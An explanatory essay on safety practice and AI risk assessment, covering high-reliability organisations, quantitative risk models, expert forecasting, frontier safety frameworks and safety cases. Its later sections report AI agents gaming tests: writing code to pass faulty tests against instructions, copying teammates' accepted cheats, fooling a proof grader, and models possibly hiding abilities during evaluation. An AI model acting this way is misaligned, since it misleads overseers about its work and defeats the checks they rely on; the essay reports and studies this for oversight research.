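The water company might require staff to sign a form every morning confirming that the pressure is normal. If they copy the number from the controller's screen and that number is wrong, the completed form will be worthless, but an auditor who counts signed forms would still find the company fully compliant. Fitting the independent gauge would protect the hospital much better, even if it produced less evidence for the auditor.

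Some paperwork is necessary, however. Davis-Besse would have been easier to investigate if NRC officials had recorded their reasons, and an airline mechanic who signs for a repair creates a record that the next mechanic needs. Rae and Provan explain how safety work can displace safety, but they don't measure how often it does. A large company could measure this by no longer requiring a form at half its sites, chosen at random, and comparing the faults that staff find and repair there with those at the other sites.

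### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better management could not prevent every accident in certain systems. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can wait until next week.

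Perrow saw a dilemma in managing such a plant. Operators need to improvise because the plant is complex, but they also need to follow central orders immediately because it is tightly coupled. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. In 1966, a metal plate that had been added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some fuel melted.

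Researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful conclusion from studying organisations that seemed to avoid disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called these high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews follow rank in routine work, but when the pace rises, authority shifts to whoever knows most. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same crew can switch between central control and improvisation.

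The choice of cases weakens both theories. Perrow started mainly from accidents, and investigators can usually find a surprising combination of causes after an accident. The high-reliability researchers started from organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Suppose 100 organisations have the same habits, and each has a 2 per cent chance of disaster every year. After 20 years, about 67 will have had no disaster. A researcher who studied only those 67 might wrongly credit their habits for their good records.

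Each side can also explain away evidence against its theory. Perrow's supporters can say that a clean record is too short, and their opponents can say that an organisation stopped being highly reliable just before its accident. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many serious near misses, which fit Perrow better, but no accidental nuclear war. The two Shuttle losses do not settle the question either. Benjamin and colleagues attribute them to complex interactions that tend not to show up when parts are tested separately, but NASA had seen the eroded O-rings and falling foam for years.

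In a fair test, researchers would study many organisations that use the same technology. Before anyone knew the organisations' results, they would rate how complex and tightly coupled each system is and how well managers train staff, respond to warnings and let people stop work. They would then count accidents and near misses per hour of operation for a decade or more. The findings would strongly support Perrow if management made little difference among similar plants, and the high-reliability researchers if it predicted large and lasting differences. American reactors come close to allowing this comparison because plants with similar designs have had different owners and rules.

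### Studies of incentives, inspection and risk assessment

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that earned the market price for electricity. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the rest over the same period. The sold reactors had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

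Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because every day of shutdown cost them profit. But Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. So there is fairly good evidence that the sales did not make ordinary safety worse, but only weak evidence that they improved it.

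Neither result measures the risk of a catastrophe. Profit gives owners a reason to prevent breakdowns that stop production, but also to postpone an inspection that requires a shutdown, as FirstEnergy did. Hausman warns that the benefit probably depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

*Managing Safety-Related Disruptions* (Blanco, Caro and Corbett, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that formal risk assessments improved safety as well as changing rules. The study used more than 25,000 monthly reports from 101 American reactors between 1985 and 1998, when the NRC was requiring every plant to search for its own weak points. After operators submitted their risk assessments, safety-related events fell by between 8 and 27 per cent a month, allowing for differences between reactors and trends over time.

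One possible reason is that operators learned to stop the same fault from happening again. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* reports that repeat events fell from 4.5 to 1.8 per cent of the total. It attributes most of the improvement to this fall, but its own figures imply only about a quarter. If 100 events fell by the average of 12 per cent to 88, repeat events would fall from 4.5 to about 1.6. Something else must have helped, perhaps the repairs that followed from the analysis or other changes at the same time. Every operator eventually had to submit an assessment, so the researchers could compare only earlier and later periods and different submission dates.

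Regulators' scrutiny may help too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating-licence reviews took longer went on to have fewer reportable safety events. The link held after many statistical controls, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not assign long reviews at random, so reactors that waited longer may also have opened with newer equipment or better procedures.

Inspections for smaller risks can be assigned at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), studied workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell by about 9 per cent compared with similar workplaces not chosen. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the reactor studies provides, although an inspector can recognise an unguarded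 saw more easily than a rare combination of failures in a reactor.

Together these studies are evidence that management and regulation make a difference. Perrow could accept all of them, because he was writing about rare system accidents, which may not become rarer even if small events do.

### Can AI companies become highly reliable?

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside recommend in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI developers learn from high-reliability organisations. Like NASA, developers work to a schedule, are tempted to rely on past success, and employ specialists whose warnings may be hard to prove. They could give safety staff the power to stop a release, reward people for reporting mistakes, and write down in advance which test results would require a delay.

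Sceptics reply that the comparison is misleading. A carrier crew practises thousands of landings with aircraft whose faults it mostly understands, while an AI company may replace its model within months. A checklist helps only if somebody knows what should be on it. If a company copies expensive procedures that do not fit its work, staff will probably start to skip them, and each skipped step that causes no visible harm will make the next one easier to accept. The company could then have both the empty paperwork that Rae and Provan describe and the drift that Vaughan describes.

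In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Operators usually notice an evident failure and can fix it, but may discover a hidden one only in an emergency. The engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Such training would undermine high-reliability practices even in a company with an excellent safety culture, because those practices depend on staff noticing small signs of trouble.

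The sceptics' case is strongest against procedures that require detailed knowledge of how the technology fails, and much weaker against rules about who may speak up, who may stop a release and who must answer a warning in writing. Such rules would have been useful at NASA and Davis-Besse even though nobody fully understood the fault. But a company that often stops for false alarms may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and its managers will be tempted to weaken the rules.

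No study has yet shown that these practices reduce serious AI failures. Companies could at least test whether their safeguards detect problems, as a refinery tests a valve it rarely uses. A small team could secretly plant a known fault in a model before an internal review, then record whether the monitors detected it, whether anyone reported it and whether managers delayed the release.

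## Estimating the likelihood and harm of AI catastrophes

Managers deciding whether to delay a release need to know how much harm it could do, but AI companies mostly have test scores. A score measures only a hazard, so Touzet and colleagues treat it as an input to a risk model.

Test scores are hard to use even as inputs to a risk estimate. A model that scores 60 on a hacking test is probably better at hacking than one that scores 50, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that such scores only show which model is better, not by how much. Suppose an attack has five steps and a test has one task for each. A model that can do four of them scores 80 per cent but still cannot complete the attack alone, so the last 20 points matter more to the risk than the first 80.

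### Multiplying three uncertain probabilities

To get from a capability to a harm, Wisakanto and colleagues split the probability of a scenario into three parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose analysts want to estimate the chance that attackers use a new model to cut off a city's water within a year. They cannot give exact figures, so they give a range for each part. The numbers in this example are invented.

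| Question | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model plan such an attack? | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| If so, does anyone use it for one? | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| If so, does the city lose its water? | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| All three | 0.006% | 5.4% | 900 |

None of the three ranges is absurdly wide, yet the highest answer is 900 times the lowest. That overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because the analysts would have to be wrong in the same direction all three times. If their errors are independent, and each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, the widths combine roughly like this:

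√((log 3)² + (log 30)² + (log 10)²) ≈ 1.85, and 10^1.85 ≈ 70

The result ranges 70-fold, from about 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 66, with 1 in 560 in the middle. The high values raise the average to about 1 in 240.

Better tests of the model would hardly narrow this range. Even if the company knew for certain whether the model could plan the attack, the range would still be about 60-fold. If the company could reduce the uncertainty about misuse from 30-fold to threefold, perhaps by studying what such attackers want and how they choose their tools, the range would shrink to 16-fold. In this example, a company that spends its whole safety budget on capability tests is addressing only the smallest of its three uncertainties.

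The parts also affect one another, since a more capable model would probably attract more attackers and do more damage in their hands. Analysts also have to count attempts, because even an attack that is unlikely to succeed becomes a serious risk if enough groups try it. If 500 groups each independently try an attack once in a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

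Wisakanto and colleagues do not ask assessors for exact probabilities. Assessors choose a band on each of two scales.

| Scale | Lowest band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, levels 1 to 6 | Marginal but not trivial | Catastrophic for the whole world |
| Likelihood, levels 0 to 8 | Odds longer than 1 to a trillion | Odds between 1 to 10 and even |

Severity covers deaths, economic damage and environmental damage, among other things. The likelihood scale distinguishes between rare events much better than the UK's National Risk Register, which puts everything below 0.2 per cent in a single band. But its seven bands span eleven powers of ten, so some must be wider than a factor of ten.

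A table then converts each of the 54 combinations into a risk level from 0 to 9. If a team still disagrees after discussion, it records the highest estimate, and the summary shows the riskiest scenario for each group of the system's characteristics. Using the highest values keeps one grave danger from being averaged with lesser ones, but it also gives a system with 20 equally dangerous scenarios the same top rating as a system with one. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still in its first user tests when the paper came out, so there was no record of whether separate teams reach similar answers with it.

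### From benchmark scores to expected losses

SaferAI, a research organisation, has gone further and estimated losses in dollars. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tested the approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. The method has six steps.

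1. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical.
2. For each scenario, they listed the stages an attacker must complete, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the probabilities multiply.
3. They estimated yearly losses in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. This baseline came from past attacks and from specialists who checked the figures.
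4. They chose two tests of AI ability. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test problem, and to estimate each part of the risk on that assumption. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The experts then discussed their reasons at a workshop and answered again separately.
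6. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each part from that expert's ranges, and multiplied them. Many repetitions gave a spread of possible losses.

The expected loss is the product of four numbers: attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and the damage per success. Suppose 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four by half, the loss becomes

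30 × 75 × 0.03 × $1.5 million = $101 million

Together, four moderate increases make the loss five times as large, and a company that tracked only the success rate would miss most of the change.

With the best AI available in October 2025, the study's expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were significantly higher still for a future AI that could solve every problem in both tests. No single part of the calculation explained most of the increase across scenarios.

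These results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. All nine assessed the same scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline figure, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer however hard the test problem was. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

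In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts were right, the totals for the other scenarios are probably too low as well.

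The use of simulated experts may also explain why AI appeared to reduce losses in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and government espionage. Their stated reason was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. If the baseline is a 90 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 million, the average loss is $10.9 million. An estimate of "between $1 million and $3 million" cuts that average by about four-fifths solely because it leaves out the rare $100 million loss.

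The large increase for phishing has a different weakness, because phishing works by deceiving people and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the gap and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their comparisons may be more useful, since defenders can check them against the attacks they see. One such comparison is that AI helps attackers more with getting into a network than with most later stages.

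*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure. To apply it to biological risk, analysts would estimate how many groups would attempt an attack, how often they would try, how likely they would be to succeed and how many people would die, first without AI and then with it. Murray and colleagues' totals cover only cyberattacks, and Touzet and colleagues found that published work on biological threats does not usually trace every step from the AI model to the harm. The estimates without AI would also be much weaker than those for cyberattacks, because biological attacks are far rarer than ransomware attacks.

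### How well experts forecast AI

All these methods rely on expert judgement, so the quality of that judgement matters. The largest test of it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

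The reference site Longterm Wiki gives median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Months of structured debate did little to reduce this eightfold difference. Several smaller disagreements could produce it. If experts gave twice the probability that superforecasters did to each of three steps, that dangerous AI will exist, that people will lose control of it, and that this would kill everyone, their final estimate would be eight times as high.

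Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also had short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

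Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the advances that later happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. This measure covers only advances that happened, so someone who had called every possible advance certain would have scored perfectly. But Todd's later scoring of other forecasts also found that both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more than AI experts.

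That is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to reject their estimate of extinction risk. The short-term questions about AI covered only what models could do, the first of the three disagreements. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time.

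Newer forecasts have mostly been about speed too. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a reasonable range of 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the model was so near the limit of what the test could measure that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but the January forecast now looks fairly good, and Cotra's reaction in March seems partly due to a noisy measurement.

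The AI Futures Project also sharply shortened its forecasts that same month. All these revisions concern when very capable AI will arrive, so they don't change the other parts of the calculation, including how much harm it would do.

### Why AI is harder to assess than a reactor

Attackers, unlike a faulty pump, look for another way to cause harm when the first is blocked, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system pursuing a goal might do the same. Murray and colleagues report that the ransomware gang Clop, which used to lock victims' files and steal copies of them, now increasingly only steals them. Backups, which protect a company against locked files, don't help against theft.

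Attackers can adapt to a safeguard and remove much of its benefit. Suppose 100 attacks a year would succeed, and a new safeguard blocks 90 of them. If 60 of the blocked attackers try another route and half get through, 40 attacks succeed instead of 10. An analyst who tested the safeguard only against the original route would estimate a 90 per cent reduction, but the actual reduction would be 60 per cent.

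Failure data are also scarcer than for pumps. Criminals seldom publicise their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, so analysts know neither the number of attempts nor the share that succeeded. Evidence inside AI companies can be just as hard to obtain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check how it reached them.

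AI models may also exploit the tests used to assess them. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, an automated review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not hiding its abilities, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A score can therefore be too high because the model cheated or too low because it hid an ability. Even if a model hides nothing, a low score is weak evidence of safety. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, because the testers may not have tried the right approach.

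Rapid progress in AI can also make risk estimates outdated. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. Murray and colleagues' procedure takes experts weeks or months, so this length could almost double during a three-month study. To deal with this, they ask experts in advance about problems that no model can yet solve. When a new model solves one, analysts can look up the estimate instead of starting again.

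This works until models have solved every problem in the test, and replacements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks to measure their difficulty would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's latest tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A rapid rise in coding ability is therefore a poor guide to risks that depend on judgement.

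### How cheating spreads between agents

Analysts can multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to estimate the chance that all of them fail, but only if the safeguards fail independently. The fire at Browns Ferry showed how a shared cause can make several safeguards fail together. AI agents that work together can also violate the independence assumption by copying one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrated this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code just to pass the faulty test, though its instructions forbade this last option. Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

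| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A rough calculation shows how much copying between agents can raise a risk estimate. Suppose four agents check one another's work, and each would cheat 7 per cent of the time alone. If they acted independently, all four would cheat in about one task in 42,000. But there is a 25 per cent chance that at least one cheats at the start. If the system accepts that cheat and each of the other three then has a 94 per cent chance of copying it, all four end up cheating in about one task in five.

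The reviewer's results also show a limit of monitoring. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves, because the rejected code stayed in the shared record as an example. Hiding rejected work from other agents might therefore help more than making the reviewer stricter.

Small details of the instructions also mattered. When agents working alone read one extra sentence stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. A company that tested its agents with slightly different wording from what it uses in practice could misjudge the rate of cheating by a factor of seven.

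Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. In a separate experiment with small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut the number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent still copied it.

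The spread had limits. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mixing models from different companies might therefore contain some failures, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

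Other cases suggest that cheating can spread among AI agents without researchers planting it. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a way to fool the automatic grader, and agents used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the rest.

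The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm in which agents picked up bad behaviour from a message board. Incidents like this are weaker evidence of contagion than Vaid's experiments. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have mostly attracted agents that would have cheated anyway. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding what each agent saw.

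Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the same arithmetic error can distort estimates of both. A company that runs 1,000 agents cannot take the failure rate of one agent in isolation and assume that failures will arrive a few at a time. It may see none for months and then hundreds in an afternoon, as might an insurer whose customers all use the same pump controller.

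### Whether the numbers help

Because of these problems, some analysts prefer not to give numbers. Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of their fault tree for superintelligence for this reason. A figure such as 0.18 per cent looks like a measurement, and people repeat it without the range. It is also easy to manipulate. In the water example, a company could choose values within the analysts' ranges that give a risk of 0.006 per cent, and a campaigner could choose values that give 5.4 per cent.

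Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find out where they disagree. Two specialists may both call an attack "unlikely" when one means 1 per cent and the other 20 per cent, and neither will notice until someone asks for a figure. A company that refuses to estimate the risk must also still decide whether to release its model, and if it does, it has judged the risk low enough.

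How precise a probability estimate needs to be depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose the attack on the city's water would do $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard would halve its probability. Even at 1 in 4,700, near the bottom of the range, the safeguard would prevent about $1.1 million of expected damage a year. If it costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying across practically the whole range, so the analysts don't need to agree on a probability.

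If the safeguard costs $20 million a year, the estimate cannot settle whether it is worth buying. At the average probability of 1 in 240, the safeguard would prevent about $21 million of damage a year and just pay for itself, but at the middle estimate of 1 in 560 it would prevent only $9 million. The average is the correct figure for expected losses, but it depends mostly on the highest and least certain possibilities. An analyst who reported only the $21 million figure would be giving managers false precision. It would be more honest to tell them that the decision depends on how likely misuse is, which nobody yet knows to within a factor of ten.

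## AI safety frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

When a risk estimate spans a factor of 70, a manager who wants to release a model can usually find a reassuring number in it. AI companies have tried to limit the temptation to use that number by publishing rules in advance. A frontier safety framework sets out how a company assesses severe risks and what it does when they rise. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such documents. They commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

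### From a listed risk to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research.

1. Risk. Someone uses a model to make a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.
2. Threshold. The lower one is a model that gives significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one is a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon as harmful as Covid-19 or worse.
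3. Evaluation. Anthropic and outside testers examine what the model can do.
4. Safeguard. At the lower threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate models that scan conversations for dangerous content), checks on users who want an exemption, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the model.
5. Decision. Staff describe the remaining risk in a report, and executives decide whether to go ahead.

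The third step is the least precisely defined. The Federal Reserve can state before a stress test that the minimum capital ratio is 4.5 per cent, but Anthropic does not specify which results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks the science is too immature. Instead, it asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment.

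### Who decides and who checks

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Separate thresholds for four dangers | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
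| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Who checks | The board and a trust see each report; outside review is compulsory only in some cases | A committee of the board | Mainly the company itself |
| If a safeguard is not ready | No fixed duty to wait unless Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Release waits at High and development stops at Critical, with an exception if rivals are less careful | Broad release waits for an approved safety case |

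No outsider can block a release under any of these frameworks. Anthropic gives the most detail about outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they receive an almost complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. But the review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust and the board must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

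OpenAI has a similar exception. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more basic objection, that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. Without one, a company can promise "sufficient" safeguards and decide for itself what is sufficient.

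Google DeepMind has the simplest rule. An internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad release, according to the monitoring site ConductAtlas. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April update as an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

A recent case shows how much these frameworks depend on the developer's own judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra. That would be consistent with OpenAI's framework if later tests had ruled out the critical level or if the safeguards were good enough for it, but OpenAI itself judged both questions.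 Its prompt announcement did at least make outsiders aware of the decision, so they could question it.

### Capability thresholds and tolerable risk

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by how much harm is tolerable and how often. Suppose a company promises to keep the chance that its model helps attackers cut off a city's water below 1 in 10,000 per year. The previous section's invented estimate for that attack ran from about 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 66, with 1 in 560 in the middle. For the company to keep its promise, its safeguards would have to stop 53 per cent of successful attacks at the low end, 94 per cent in the middle and 99.3 per cent at the high end.

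A capability threshold would require safeguards in all three cases without specifying how good they must be. The risk threshold gives a target, but that target varies widely with an unreliable estimate. As a compromise, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This is sensible, and it would also help if companies published their calculations, so that outsiders could see which assumption about attackers had determined the level.

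Other industries have had explicit limits for decades. These are guidelines from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and from the Netherlands.

| Risk | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker in a hazardous job (Britain) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public exposed to the hazard (Britain) | 1 in 10,000 |
| One accident that kills 50 or more (Britain) | 1 in 5,000 |
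| One accident that kills 10 or more (Netherlands) | 1 in 100,000 |
| One accident that kills 100 or more (Netherlands) | 1 in 10 million |

Under the rule "as low as reasonably practicable", British operators already within the risk limit must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator usually regards an individual's risk as broadly acceptable only when it is below about 1 in a million per year. The rule would suit AI because a company could apply it without an exact estimate of the risk. The company would have to explain why it had rejected each safeguard it could afford.

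The Dutch limits become stricter faster than the number of deaths rises. For an accident that kills N people or more, the highest tolerated frequency is

F = 10⁻³ / N²

For a million deaths, that gives 10⁻¹⁵, or once in a quadrillion years. No test or record could confirm a rate that low, just as test flights cannot confirm aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. The British limit for an accident that kills 50 people is much looser and easier to compare with current estimates for AI. The experts' median of 3 per cent for human extinction by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 1 in 2,600 per year, almost twice the British limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is within the limit, but the limit is for an accident that kills 50 people, not everyone. Both figures are guesses about the whole industry, so they cannot show that any one company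 has broken a limit, but companies avoid this comparison when they don't state a tolerable risk.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes it, and a regulator or reviewer looks for flaws in it. The water company might claim that its AI controller will leave the hospital without water no more than once in 1,000 years, and support this with four smaller claims.

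| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller wrongly stops the pumps about once in five years | Eight wrong shutdowns in a year at 40 similar stations |
| Staff restart the pumps nine times out of ten | Two failures in 20 drills |
| The tank has water 19 days out of 20 | Daily inspections, which found it empty 18 times in a year |
| No single fault defeats all three protections | A pressure gauge that bypasses the controller, and a valve that opens without power |

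If the fourth claim holds, the figures in the other three multiply to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year. A reviewer asks when the drills took place and learns that all 20 were in the daytime. If staff fail half the time at night, they fail 30 per cent of the time overall, and the hospital loses its water about once in 330 years. The layout helps the reviewer by showing which claim the drills had to support.

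Operators of British nuclear and chemical plants wrote safety cases before the offshore oil industry made them widely known. On 6 July 1988, a crew on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night crew did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. In 1990, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators be required to show a regulator that they had identified and controlled the major hazards, rather than just comply with a list of detailed rules. Regulations in 1992 made safety cases compulsory offshore.

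Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 38 years since. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that safety cases work. By the rule of three, 38 years without such a disaster rule out only yearly rates above about 8 per cent, and operators made many other changes after Piper Alpha, such as better emergency shut-off valves.

### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

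In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not made this clear when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

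Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this. When a company asks people to show that a system is safe, she argued, they will look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that most writing on safety cases consisted of opinions and instructions, with very little data on whether safety cases work.

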